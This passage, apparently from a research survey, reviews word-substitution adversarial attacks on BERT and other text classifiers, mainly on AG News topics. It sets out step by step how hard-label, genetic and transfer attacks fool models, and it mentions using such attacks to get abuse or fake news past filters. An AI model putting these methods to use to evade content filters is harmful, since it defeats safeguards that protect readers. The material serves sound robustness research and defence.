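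The CLARE paper offers a fairer comparison because it tested several attacks on the same BERT model with the same similarity function. CLARE succeeded on 79.1% of the AG News items, BERT-Attack on 63.4% and TextFooler on 56.1%. The last two figures are far below those in the table, possibly because Li, Zhang and colleagues kept the punctuation, which the TextFooler experiments had removed. They found that removing it made the classifier more vulnerable.

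CLARE's insertions alone succeeded 68.1% of the time, its replacements 66.7% and its merges 47.2%. Combining all three raised the success rate about 11 percentage points above that of insertions alone.

Attacks succeed less often when the altered text has to read naturally. When the researchers stopped requiring each replacement to be plausible in context according to the language model, CLARE's success rate rose to 95.7%. When they limited TextFooler to the more fluent candidates, its success rate fell from 56.1% to 23.1%. Success rates also don't measure how many of an attack's replacements are true synonyms. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* found that only about 20% of PWWS's replacements on AG News were synonyms in the sense the sentence required.

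### The evolutionary attack of 2026

Greedy attacks change a single text one word at a time. A genetic algorithm instead keeps a population of altered texts, combines the most promising ones and adds random changes. In the BERT-Attack experiments, an early version from 2018 needed about 3,500 queries per AG News item and left BERT's accuracy at 51%, while BERT-Attack needed 213 queries and left it at 10.6%.

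GAversary, by Singh and colleagues, is a faster successor. It stores each altered text as a list of replacements and their positions. Each text in the first generation has up to five replacements. Texts that come closer to fooling the classifier are more likely to become parents, and a new text inherits each parent's replacements with a probability of one half. The algorithm then picks a random word, ignoring stop words, and finds candidates that fit the surrounding words, up to four on either side. It keeps the candidate that moves the prediction furthest towards an error. Choosing words at random helps it avoid getting stuck with replacements that looked good at the start. It does not check part of speech or require a minimum similarity to the original.

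BERT's accuracy on AG News fell from 95.1% to 73.2% under GAversary, 81.6% under BAE and 82.9% under A2T, a 2021 attack that ranks words by their gradients. GAversary changed 12.3% of the words, while the other two changed between 7% and 8%. GAversary lowered the accuracy of older classifiers more, from 91.6% to 56.9% for a convolutional network and to 62.1% for an LSTM.

BERT did much better here than against TextFooler, but it has not necessarily become more robust, because the comparison included neither TextFooler nor CLARE. TextFooler replaced nearly twice as large a share of the words in its developers' tests and used 357 queries per item, compared with GAversary's 218. CLARE fooled BERT on 79.1% of the items in its developers' tests while changing only 6.1% of the words.

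### Topics are harder to flip than sentiment

Several groups ran the same attack on AG News and on film reviews, which a classifier labels as positive or negative. Each cell shows the success rate, followed by the share of words changed.

| Attack and victim model | AG News | Film reviews | Average review length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry-based, convolutional network | 86.5%; 16.3% | 96.1%; 3.2% | 258 words |
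| Geometry-based, LSTM | 87.1%; 14.9% | 99.1%; 3.0% | 258 words |
| PWWS, word-based convolutional network | 37.4%; 16.8% | 93.6%; 3.8% | 326 words |
| TextFooler, BERT | 86.7%; 22.0% | 85.0%; 6.1% | 215 words |
| BERT-Attack, BERT | 88.7%; 15.4% | 87.5%; 4.4% | 215 words |
| BAE, BERT | 14.3%; 7.3% | 56.7%; 13.7% | 20 words |
| A2T, BERT | 12.9%; 7.7% | 29.1%; 12.0% | 20 words |
| GAversary, BERT | 23.1%; 12.3% | 76.8%; 20.7% | 20 words |

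The geometry-based attack changes a similar number of words in news items and reviews, about six in a 43-word news item and about eight in a 258-word review. The percentages differ widely, at about 15% for news and 3% for reviews, mainly because news items are shorter. The attack still fails more often on news.

The short reviews are a better test because they are half as long as the news items. BAE, A2T and GAversary succeeded far more often on these reviews than on AG News. TextFooler succeeded about equally often on both, but it had to replace only about three words (16.7%) in a 20-word review, compared with about nine in a news item.

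Reviews are not always easier to flip than news. CLARE succeeded on 79.7% of Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, almost the same as on AG News, and it changed more of the words in the reviews (10.3% against 6.1%). In *A Modified Word Saliency-Based Adversarial Attack on Text Classification Models*, Waghela, Rakshit and Sen (2024) found that their modified PWWS fooled ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on 65.0% of news items but only 42.5% of film reviews. It fooled RoBERTa more often on reviews (95.5%) than on news (72.5%). The results from this paper deserve little weight. The tests covered only 200 items per model, the text assigns the 95.5% to AG News while the results table assigns it to film reviews, and the sample "AG News" item is plainly a sentence about a film star.

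### Possible reasons for the difference

Meng and Wattenhofer suggest that a classifier with several classes may be harder to fool than one with two, and that longer texts may be easier to attack. They did not test either idea separately. Length can't be the whole explanation, because short reviews are also easier to flip than news.

The effect of the number of classes is difficult to isolate. CLARE succeeded less often on encyclopedia entries with 14 categories (65.8%) than on AG News with four (79.1%), which fits the suggestion that more classes make attacks harder. However, the encyclopedia classifier was also more accurate before the attack (99.3% against 95.0%), and Jin and colleagues found that more accurate models are generally harder to attack. More classes also help the attacker in one respect, since any wrong label counts as a success.

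As with misspellings, the reason may be that a news item contains more clues to its topic than a review does to its verdict. Li, Ma and colleagues also think classifiers judge long reviews by only a few words.

Experiments with random replacements support this idea. Ren and colleagues replaced words with randomly chosen synonyms until the label changed or they ran out of words. They replaced about 22% of the words on average in both news items and film reviews. Of the texts it had originally classified correctly, the convolutional network then misclassified 18% of the news items and 48% of the film reviews. Long reviews give the method more attempts, which may explain part of the gap. TextFooler's test with randomly chosen words avoids this problem because its film reviews were shorter than its news items. The replacements flipped about 21% of the reviews and 14% of the news items, even though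 the test changed a smaller share of the words in the reviews.

A single synonym sometimes flips a label even though an article contains many clues to its topic. This is probably because a classifier learns how often words occur in each section of the news, and synonyms can differ greatly in where and how often they appear. "Killer" and "slayer" mean nearly the same thing, but journalists do not use them equally often or in the same kinds of story. If a synonym is rare, the model has had few examples to learn from. This explanation fits the success of plain word counts on AG News, described earlier, but the attack experiments do not test it directly.

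### Nouns, names and source labels

CLARE's edits are the best measure of which words matter. On AG News, 64% of its replacements changed nouns, 17% adjectives and 7% verbs. About 48% of its insertions went into noun phrases. All its merges involved noun phrases because the researchers restricted merges to them.

Li, Zhang and colleagues infer that topic classifiers rely heavily on characteristic nouns. This is plausible, but the figures alone do not prove it, because news writing is full of nouns and an attack that chose words at random would also change many of them. A firm conclusion would require knowing what proportion of the words CLARE could have changed were nouns, and how much changing a noun affects the classifier compared with changing a verb.

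The nouns an attack can change also depend on where it gets its substitutes. In an item about the resignation of the US government's cybersecurity chief, "cybersecurity" was an obvious clue. TextFooler could not replace the word because it was missing from its table of vectors. CLARE's language model produced substitutes including "security", "surveillance" and "encryption".

Attacks also often replace names. Singh and colleagues noticed that all three attacks they compared replaced proper nouns and abbreviations, such as swapping Melbourne for other Australian cities. City names have similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts, even though they refer to different places. In one of CLARE's examples, the attack changed a baseball report's dateline from "LOS ANGELES" to "Milwaukee NEXT". The classifier's label changed from Sports to World, even though the report still described innings,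 home runs and a final score.

The attack counts as a success because the altered report still belongs under Sports. But the report is now false, like the space tourism item with the wrong weekday. Singh and colleagues suggest that future attacks should detect names and leave them unchanged, but none of the papers reports how much this would lower success rates.

Many AG News items include the name of a news agency, such as AP or Reuters, or a newspaper byline, and these may influence the classifier too. One item in the GAversary paper describes Greece after the Olympics and ends with the name of *The Christian Science Monitor*. Replacing "Games" with "time" changed a convolutional network's label. The word "Science" in the newspaper's name could have made Sci/Tech more likely, or "Games" could have been the main clue to Sports. The paper prints the altered text without the labels, so both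 explanations are guesses. Repeating the attack after removing agency names and bylines from the whole collection would show how much they matter.

### Which topics change places

In *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024) counted how often items from each AG News class moved to each of the others. They attacked an LSTM with 90% accuracy. The totals in the last column are sums of the published figures.

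| Original class | To World | To Sports | To Business | To Sci/Tech | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | – | 2.4% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 15.2% |
| Sports | 27.7% | – | 0% | 0.7% | 28.4% |
| Business | 9.8% | 0.7% | – | 14.9% | 25.4% |
| Sci/Tech | 14.5% | 0.3% | 18.2% | – | 33.0% |

Sci/Tech items flipped more than twice as often as World items. Items often flipped between Business and Sci/Tech, as expected, since both sections cover technology companies. More than a quarter of Sports items flipped to World, but hardly any items from other sections flipped to Sports. A possible explanation, which the researchers did not test, is that a text needs specialised words to look like a sports report, while World covers so many subjects that almost any text could fit.

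Their method converted each item into a vector, shifted the vector slightly in the direction that increased the classifier's error, and generated a new text from the result, rather than replacing words in the original. Converting an item to a vector and back could change the story completely, even without the shift. An item about American cyclists at the Athens Olympics came back as one about Australian and Indian cricket. The table therefore shows which classes lie close together for this LSTM, and only suggests which articles would flip if an attacker replaced a few words.

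Examples from the other attacks fit the same pattern. CLARE moved an item about a partnership between Yahoo and Adobe from Business to Sci/Tech by changing "Web services" to "Web Explorer". PWWS did the same to another item by replacing "publishing" with "publication". The Osaka murder report, which went from World to Sports, is an exception. The researchers selected all of these examples, so they can't show how common each change is.

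### Borderline labels

The debatable labels described earlier may also make some items easy to flip. When Li, Zhang and colleagues asked crowd workers to classify unaltered AG News items, 71% of the answers matched the official labels. The researchers blamed the mismatches on overlap between categories such as Business and Sci/Tech. In the PWWS study, workers matched the labels of only 63.9% of the unaltered items. Meng and Wattenhofer found 90% agreement, but they took the majority answer from five workers, which hides individual disagreements.

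One of PWWS's successful attacks was on an article reporting that South Korea's allies were playing down the news that its scientists had experimented with enriching uranium. The classifier labelled the article Sci/Tech with 74% confidence, but replacing "nuclear" with "atomic" changed the label to World with 87% confidence. An editor would probably put a story about diplomatic reactions in the World section, so the label counted as an error is arguably the better one.

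The studies report reader disagreement and attack success rates separately, so they do not show how many successful attacks involve articles whose category readers disagree about. If many do, part of the measured vulnerability comes from forcing each story into a single category. That would not explain cases such as the baseball report, which is still obviously about sport after the attack.

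## Do the altered articles still say the same thing?

Many altered articles no longer mean what the originals meant, although most still belong under the same topic. The space tourism item shows how much the damage varies. Singh and colleagues show that BAE turned its headline, "Congress Passes Bill Allowing Space Tours", into "Congress senate Bill Allowing Space Tours". The headline lost its verb, but a reader can still tell what it is about. A2T, which moved the vote to Thursday, also changed "outer space" to "outside space". GAversary did the least harm. It replaced "final frontier" with "ultimate frontier" and "Congress" with "Senate", which is accurate because the Senate had passed the bill.

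Some examples are much worse. In one from *RTD-Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks, a police "fraud squad chief" became a "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier's label changed from Sci/Tech to World. In another, the Schröder family adopt a Russian orphan called Victoria in the original article but "enact" one called Clockwork in the altered version.

All of these count as successes because the label changed and the text passed the attack program's own checks. Critics object that these checks are so loose that most successes are not valid adversarial examples.

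### How readers rated the replacements

Hauser, Meng and colleagues made the most detailed case for this objection in *BERT is Robust!* (2021). They trained BERT on AG News and on short Yelp reviews, then ran four attacks on 1,000 texts from each. For each attack, they showed crowd workers 100 replacements, with the original and altered wording side by side, the change highlighted, and a few surrounding words included. Five workers rated each replacement from 1 to 7 on whether it preserved the meaning of the passage.

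| Attack | Success rate on AG News | Average rating | Replacements rated 5 or higher | Estimated share of successes that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 2.70 | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

A rating of 5 means "somewhat agree", so the standard is not demanding. The workers also rated a separate set of word pairs without context. PWWS did noticeably better on these, averaging 3.83. Its synonyms are often related to the original word, but not in the sense the sentence requires.

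The ratings are lower than those in the papers that introduced the attacks. Hauser and colleagues think this is because earlier studies often asked whether two whole texts were similar. If two long texts differ by only a few words, people tend to say yes without studying the differences. The question is also hard to word clearly. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, so the researchers added an explanation and an example.

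### From single words to whole articles

The last column of the table comes from a calculation. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every replacement in it is valid. Let v be the share of replacements that readers accept, and p(i) the share of successful attacks that replace exactly i words. Then

p(valid attack) ≈ Σ_i p(i) × v^i

For TextFooler, v is 0.24. An attack that replaces one word has a 24% chance of being valid. With two words the chance is 0.24², or 5.8%, and with three it is 1.4%. Suppose that 10% of successful attacks replace one word, 10% replace two, 20% replace three and 60% replace five. The total is

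0.10 × 0.24 + 0.10 × 0.24² + 0.20 × 0.24³ + 0.60 × 0.24⁵ ≈ 0.033

Only 3.3% of these attacks would be valid, and most of those would be attacks that replaced a single word. Using the real distributions, Hauser and colleagues estimate that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

The formula treats the replacements in an article as independent of each other. The researchers acknowledge that they are not, but believe this makes the estimate too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept a passage with several changes. The estimate could also be too low. If 24% of attacked articles contained only good replacements and the rest only bad ones, v would still be 0.24, but 24% of the attacks would be valid instead of 4%. Good replacements probably cluster to some extent, since some articles use words with many close synonyms. The study did not ask readers to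 rate whole articles with every change highlighted, which would settle the question.

The standard is also stricter than the definition of an adversarial example, which requires the correct label to stay the same but allows details to change. The estimate therefore shows that these attacks rarely preserve meaning, but it does not show that 96% of the altered news items belong under a different topic.

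### Synonyms in the wrong sense

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee investigated why the replacements were poor. They examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in 4,140 AG News items to fool BERT. A program identified each original word's sense in its sentence and checked whether the new word was a synonym in that sense.

About 20% of the replacements were synonyms of the original word in the sense the article used. Another 75% were synonyms of a different sense of the word, and about 4% were other forms of the same word, such as a verb in another tense. The paper's example is "I highly recommend it". WordNet lists "commend" for the sense in which "recommend" expresses approval, and "urge" and "advocate" for the sense of pushing for something. PWWS pools the synonyms from both senses and picks whichever word harms the classifier most.

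TextFooler's source of substitutes contains even fewer synonyms. Among the 30 words nearest to an original word in its table of vectors, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense. When BERT filled in a hidden word, its top 30 suggestions included an average of only 0.08 synonyms in the right sense.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because programs that identify word senses make mistakes and WordNet's lists of synonyms are narrow. CLARE replaced "the chipmaker" with "Qualcomm", which suited the story but would fail this test. But Chiang and Lee print examples of replacements outside the synonym lists, and most are plainly unrelated to the original words.

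### Why the automatic checks miss bad replacements

Attack programs use similarity scores, and sometimes a grammar checker, to reject bad replacements. Chiang and Lee tested all of these checks on AG News.

A table of word vectors has only one vector for each word, covering all its senses, so a replacement that matches one sense scores well even in a sentence that uses another. The researchers measured how well the similarity score separated synonyms in the right sense from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.98 for antonyms, whose vectors the designers had deliberately pushed apart, and at least 0.90 for random words, but only 0.63 for synonyms in the wrong sense. For other forms of the same word it was 0.43, because "recommends" is closer to "recommend" than most true synonyms are. Raising the minimum similarity therefore favours ungrammatical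 word forms over real synonyms.

Sentence similarity has a different weakness. Two passages that share most of their words receive similar vectors, whatever the remaining words mean. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words with random common words, the similarity to the original stayed above roughly 0.80. Replacing words with antonyms scored about as high as replacing them with synonyms. Attacks often set the minimum similarity at about 0.85 or lower.

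TextFooler's sentence check was even looser. Hauser and colleagues found that the program compared each new version with the previous one, not with the original article, so every step could pass the check while the text drifted further from the original.

The grammar checker, a free program called LanguageTool, missed most wrong verb forms. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 AG News items in which it found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per item.

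### The topic usually survives

Readers can still tell which category a text belongs to when its wording is clumsy. When Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, they asked people to classify 100 altered film reviews along with the originals, and the two sets of labels agreed 92% of the time. This finding has held up better than the claim that TextFooler preserves meaning.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people reviews of up to 50 words. The participants gave the official label to 85.9% of the reviews that TextFooler had altered and 88.8% of the unaltered ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But they suspected that a computer had altered 61.5% of the TextFooler reviews, compared with 21.4% of the unaltered ones. Other attacks often changed a review's verdict. Participants gave the official label to only 55.4% of the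 reviews altered by BAE or CLARE, barely better than chance.

That result does not apply directly to news, because replacing a word with its opposite can reverse a review's verdict but usually doesn't change a news report's topic.

Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o AG News items that five hard-label attacks had altered to fool BERT, with at most 100 queries per item. They asked it to classify each text and to judge whether it fully understood the content.

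| | AG News | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Official label given to unaltered texts | 89.4% | 91.5% |
| Official label given to altered texts | 73.2% to 87.4% | 60.6% to 66.2% |
| Altered texts fully understood | 9.7% to 15.5% | 28.4% to 38.0% |

Altered news items kept their official topic far more often than short film reviews kept their verdict. The longer Yelp reviews kept their official label even more often (92.0% to 94.7% across the five attacks). Even the attack that replaced 39% of the words left 79% of its AG News items with their official topic.

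GPT-4o fully understood few of the altered news items, but the paper does not report how many unaltered items GPT-4o would have understood. That figure may have been well below 100%, because AG News items are clipped summaries, often with leftover formatting codes. The comparison between attacks hints at this, since GPT-4o fully understood 15.5% of items after the attack that replaced 14% of the words, not much more than the 9.7% after the one that replaced 39%. GPT-4o may also have misclassified some items that a person would have placed correctly. Guo and colleagues asked people to label altered film reviews, but not altered news.

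### What remains under stricter limits

If loose checks explain the high success rates, tighter checks should lower them. Hauser and colleagues corrected TextFooler's sentence check so that it always compared the altered text with the original, then raised the minimum word and sentence similarities step by step. They started with no sentence check and a minimum word similarity of 0.5, the setting in the software they used.

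| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

On AG News, the uncorrected attack used the same minimum scores as the second row and succeeded 85.0% of the time. Comparing each version with the original was therefore enough to remove most of its successes.

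Morris and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier, using reviews and tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. People rated how well TextFooler preserved meaning at 3.28 out of 5 on average, where 4 means "agree". The researchers then set the minimum similarity scores at the level where people would agree, which was 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences. With these limits and LanguageTool added, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, and the ratings for meaning rose to about 4.

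The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Removing that limit brought the rate back up to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check changed it by less than two percentage points. The stricter attack supposedly introduced no grammatical errors, but the same program, LanguageTool, was used both to filter the replacements and to check the results. Chiang and Lee found that many of the replacements were wrong verb forms that LanguageTool had missed.

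Some of the remaining examples are hard to fault. In one from Morris and colleagues, a review advised readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack by Philip Glass. Changing "film" to "films" was enough to switch BERT's classification from negative to positive.

The stricter limits also reject some good replacements. Hauser and colleagues point out that readers accepted many words that scored below the minimum Morris and colleagues required. The success rates in the table therefore describe what TextFooler can find within those limits. A better search might find more valid examples.

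People can find word substitutions that fool a classifier. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) analyses 170 film reviews altered by crowd workers, who chose their own replacements and could check the model's response. The workers needed about 11 queries per successful example, compared with 140,000 for one of the automated attacks. The words they replaced were typically about twice as common as the substitutes, whereas the words TextFooler replaced were about twelve times as common as its substitutes. When independent readers checked sentiment, grammar and naturalness, the workers did about as well as the automated attacks. A similar experiment with news items would show whether careful writers can also disguise a topic.

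Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, ran automated attacks on five language tasks, none of them news classification, and discarded about 90% of the resulting examples. The paper's summary says these had changed the meaning or misled readers. The 90% figure is widely cited, but it makes valid examples seem rarer than they are. According to the paper's detailed results, automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples because they failed to fool two other models or had too many changed words. Human reviewers rejected roughly half or more of the rest. The remaining examples, together with some from other sources, still cut the average score of ELECTRA, a model related to BERT, from 93 to 42.

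### A defence built on random replacements

Hauser and colleagues suspected that the attacks work mainly by giving BERT unfamiliar words. On AG News, the words that TextFooler replaced appeared a median of 736 times in the training set, and their substitutes only 18 times. The original words were most typical of the correct topic 67% of the time, compared with 25% for the substitutes, the rate expected by chance with four topics. This supports the earlier explanation of why "slayer" can have a different effect from "killer". However, BERT-Attack also succeeds with much more common substitutes, which appeared a median of 344 times, against 585 for the words they replaced.

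Their defence exposes BERT to such words in advance. During training, a program finds the 40% of words that most affect the model's error, ignoring stop words. It replaces them at random with words with a similarity of at least 0.5, favouring less similar ones because attacks do the same. BERT then trains on both the original and altered articles.

The second step happens when BERT classifies an article. The program makes eight copies of it and randomly replaces 40% of the words in each, again ignoring stop words. It then adds up the raw scores for each class across the copies and returns the class with the highest total. An attack depends on a particular combination of words, which the random replacements are likely to break up.

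| Version of BERT | Accuracy on unaltered AG News | TextFooler's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.6% | 85.0% |
| Training with random replacements | 94.8% | 52.4% |
| The same training, with eight copies | 93.8% | 3.9% |
| Ordinary training, with eight copies | 87.9% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial training | 92.8% | 34.5% |

Training with random replacements took five and a half hours, while the adversarial training in the last row, which generates new attacks throughout training, took 160 hours.

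The researchers built the attacks against the model without the eight copies, then counted how many still worked once the copies were added, so the 3.9% does not apply to an attacker who can query the complete system. They expect random replacements to confuse that attacker's search too, but they did not test this. The defence also does not prove that the altered articles were invalid, since it might equally well correct the model's mistake on an article with a rare but perfect synonym.

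### Does an attacker need to go unnoticed?

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that an attack need not look natural. Someone who posts abuse wants to get past the filter and still be understood. Putting a space in the middle of a swear word and adding a few friendly words at the end may achieve both, and they have no reason to hide the changes. The researchers therefore prioritize succeeding, preserving the message and using few queries over fluency and small edits. They accept that fake news works better if it reads naturally.

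Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasise this last point. A false story has to fool its readers as well as the filter, and odd wording makes readers suspicious. Their participants suspected 87% of the altered reviews with the least clear meaning, but only 26% of those with the clearest. The researchers accept that human judgement matters less if the attacked system neither involves nor affects people.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) offers a way to decide between these positions. They argue that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should be able to describe at least one realistic situation in which those rules apply. For news, the answer depends on whether the altered article has to persuade people. A program that sorts thousands of articles by topic will file the "hoax battalion leiter" story under World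 even if no reader would take it seriously, but the same wording would ruin a false story meant to persuade people.

Chen and colleagues tested their argument with ROCKET, an attack that uses misspellings, extra spaces and distracting words without hiding them. It fooled a hate speech classifier 72.4% of the time with about 19 queries per text. Against a classifier that separated trusted news from satire, hoaxes and propaganda, it succeeded only 7.2% of the time with about 300 queries. BERT-Attack succeeded 7.0% of the time with nearly 4,000 queries, and TextFooler 0.4%. Giving up natural wording greatly reduced the number of queries needed to attack the news classifier but hardly raised the success rate.

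## Do attacks work without inside knowledge, and do they reach large language models?

Attacks can succeed when the attacker sees only the victim model's label (hard-label attacks), and even when the attacker prepares the altered text entirely on other models (transfer attacks). On AG News, hard-label attacks flip most of BERT's correct classifications, and a recent transfer attack flips more than half of them with ten queries. The transfer attack works less well on large language models than on BERT, but researchers have attacked only old large language models on news topics.

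### Working back from an error

Without confidence scores, an attacker can't rank words as TextFooler does. Hard-label attacks therefore start with a heavily altered text that the classifier gets wrong, then undo as much of the alteration as they can while the text is still misclassified.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, do this in three stages:

1. The attack replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random choices from the 50 nearest words in a table of vectors, until the label changes.
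2. It calculates how much closer to the original the text would be with each changed word restored, and tries the most helpful restoration first. When a restoration leaves the label wrong, the attack keeps it and recalculates. It stops when every remaining restoration would correct the label.
3. It looks for closer synonyms for the words that are still changed. To save queries, it tries only five random synonyms for each word and keeps the best one that preserves the error. It then compares nearby words, without querying the victim, to estimate which direction in the vector space brings the text closer to the original, and looks for a synonym in that direction.

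For the invented headline from earlier, "Chipmaker shares fall after weak sales forecast", the random start might produce "Chipmaker stakes decline after feeble sale projection", which the classifier labels Sci/Tech. The label stays wrong when the attack restores "fall" and "weak", so it keeps those original words. Restoring "shares", "sales" or "forecast" would bring back the Business label, so those three replacements remain. The result is the same headline that TextFooler produced, but without using confidence scores.

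Restoration took only five queries here, but longer texts can require many more. With n changed words, it can take up to n(n + 1)/2 queries. In a test against a convolutional network on AG News, the random start changed 43% of the words, or about 19 in an average item, so one round of restoration could take 190 queries.

With 1,000 queries per item, HQA-Attack reduced that share to 8.8%. The share fell only to 16.5% without the restoration stage and to 11.3% without the search for closer synonyms. Against BERT, HQA-Attack changed 11.0% of the words, while three earlier hard-label attacks changed 16% to 18%.

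All four attacks left BERT with 2.8% accuracy because they share the same random start. If the random start fools the classifier, the attack succeeds, and the later stages only improve the text. The share of words changed is therefore a better way to compare these attacks than their success rates.

Some of the successes are also doubtful because the official labels seem wrong. In one of the paper's examples, an item about witnesses due to testify against a Colombian drug baron, the attack replaced "kingpin" with "punisher" in one place and "studs" in another. BERT then labelled the item Sports, an LSTM labelled it Business and a convolutional network labelled it World. Liu and colleagues present all three as mistakes, which leaves Sci/Tech as the official label, although World suits the story best. In their other example, all three models labelled a report on gene therapy Sci/Tech, which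 they also count as a mistake.

### Sampling instead of greedy search

When limited to a few hundred queries or fewer, HQA-Attack often uses them up before it has restored enough words. Guo and colleagues designed LBA ("low-query budget hard-label attack") for such small budgets. They argue that existing hard-label attacks are greedy, as TextFooler is, and so miss good combinations of replacements.

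LBA also begins with a random start and restores some words. It then repeatedly picks one of the changed positions at random and proposes a new synonym for it. Before spending a query, it calculates an acceptance rate for the proposal:

α = min(1, [π(x′) × g(x\* | x′)] / [π(x\*) × g(x′ | x\*)])

Here x\* is the current text and x′ is the proposed one. The function π estimates how promising a text is, and g depends on how similar each text is to the original. LBA compares α with a random number and queries the victim only if α is larger, so rejected proposals use no queries. The randomness also lets the search sometimes accept a text that looks worse, which can get it out of a dead end. The formula comes from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a method for drawing samples from a distribution that is too complex to sample directly.

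The estimate π is the product of two parts. The first measures quality, with half of its weight on how many of the initial changes have been undone, a quarter on similarity in meaning, and the rest on grammar and fluency. The second replaces the missing confidence scores. LBA counts how often a change at each position appeared in texts that fooled the victim, and treats positions with high counts as important.

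The table shows the results against BERT on AG News. TextHoaxer is one of the earlier hard-label attacks.

| Query budget | Success rate of all three attacks | Words changed by LBA | Words changed by HQA-Attack | Words changed by TextHoaxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 33.7% | 25.4% |
| 200 | 86.0% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| 300 | 87.7% | 12.7% | 14.9% | 17.7% |

LBA succeeds no more often than the other attacks, again because they all share a random start, but it changes far fewer words when queries are limited. Its lead over HQA-Attack in the share of words changed shrinks from 19 percentage points at 100 queries to two at 300. Even at its best, LBA changes five or six words in an average item.

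*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the original text instead of a heavily altered version and looks for a small set of words that keeps the label from changing. The attack keeps a candidate set fixed, masks other words at random and records how often the label stays the same. In the film review phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" and "character" preserved the label reliably, but keeping "great" alone did not. Testing words as a set lets the attack find words that matter only in combination, which ranking words one at a time can miss. The attack then replaces the words in that set with synonyms. At 100 queries it outperformed seven other hard-label attacks, but the tests used reviews, questions from Yahoo and sentence pairs, not news.

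### Preparing the attack on other models

A transfer attack does most of its work before the victim sees anything. To attack BERT, *SEP-Attack* uses four surrogates: ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network. The attacker runs these models, so their confidence scores are visible and queries to them are unlimited. The attack combines the scores into one number:

δ(X) = Σ_n w_n × [M_n(X, y) − max over y′ ≠ y of M_n(X, y′)]

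M_n(X, y) is the probability that surrogate n gives to the correct class y for the text X, and w_n is that surrogate's weight. Suppose there are two surrogates, each with a weight of 0.5. If one favours the correct class by 0.5 and the other favours a wrong class by 0.3, δ is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.1. The attack is designed to make δ as low as possible.

The attacker can't know in advance which surrogates are most like the victim. SEP-Attack therefore generates many random sets of weights and selects four that differ strongly from one another. For each set, it runs ten rounds of the following steps:

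1. Rank the words by deleting each in turn and recalculating δ.
2. Replace words in roughly that order, each time with the synonym that lowers δ most, until the changes reach 20% of the text. In a 43-word item, this takes nine words.
3. Restore the words that contribute least, until the changes fall to 15% or less, or six words in the same item.

The extra replacements compensate for errors in the ranking. Deleting a word also changes its context, so the ranking can underrate a word that matters when the attack replaces it.

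This produces 40 candidate texts. Some may fool the surrogates only because of their exact wording, and these are unlikely to work on a different model. SEP-Attack tests for this by swapping some replacements for close synonyms and recalculating δ. It prefers candidates whose δ stays low and sends the best ones to the victim. The attack succeeds if any of them changes the label.

In one example, a business item reported a prediction that Britain would have no jobs for unskilled workers within ten years. The attack replaced "jobs" with "tasks", "workers" with "assistants" and "organisation" with "organisms", among other changes. BERT then labelled the item Sci/Tech.

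The table shows SEP-Attack's success rates against BERT with ten queries. The third column gives the 15% limit, calculated from the average text lengths in Guo and colleagues' samples.

| Collection | Average length | Words the attack may change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 words | 3 | 70.2% |
| AG News | 43 words | 6 | 58.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 152 words | 22 | 93.0% |
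| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 215 words | 32 | 99.1% |

The percentage limit lets the attack change many more words in long reviews, which probably explains part of its higher success rate on them. It can't explain why short film reviews flip more often than news items, because the attack may change only half as many words in those reviews. As with other word-replacement attacks, news topics are harder to flip than verdicts in reviews.

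On AG News, success rates were slightly higher for an LSTM (63.2%) and a convolutional network (63.7%). Two earlier transfer attacks succeeded only 12.7% and 22.4% of the time against BERT. Most of the improvement does not come from the choice of weights or candidates, since SEP-Attack still succeeded 57.3% of the time with randomly chosen weights and 58.4% without the test for robust candidates. Making more changes before pruning mattered more. Stopping after changing 17.5% of the words instead of 20% lowered the success rate to 50.2%, while continuing to 22.5% raised it only to 59.6%.

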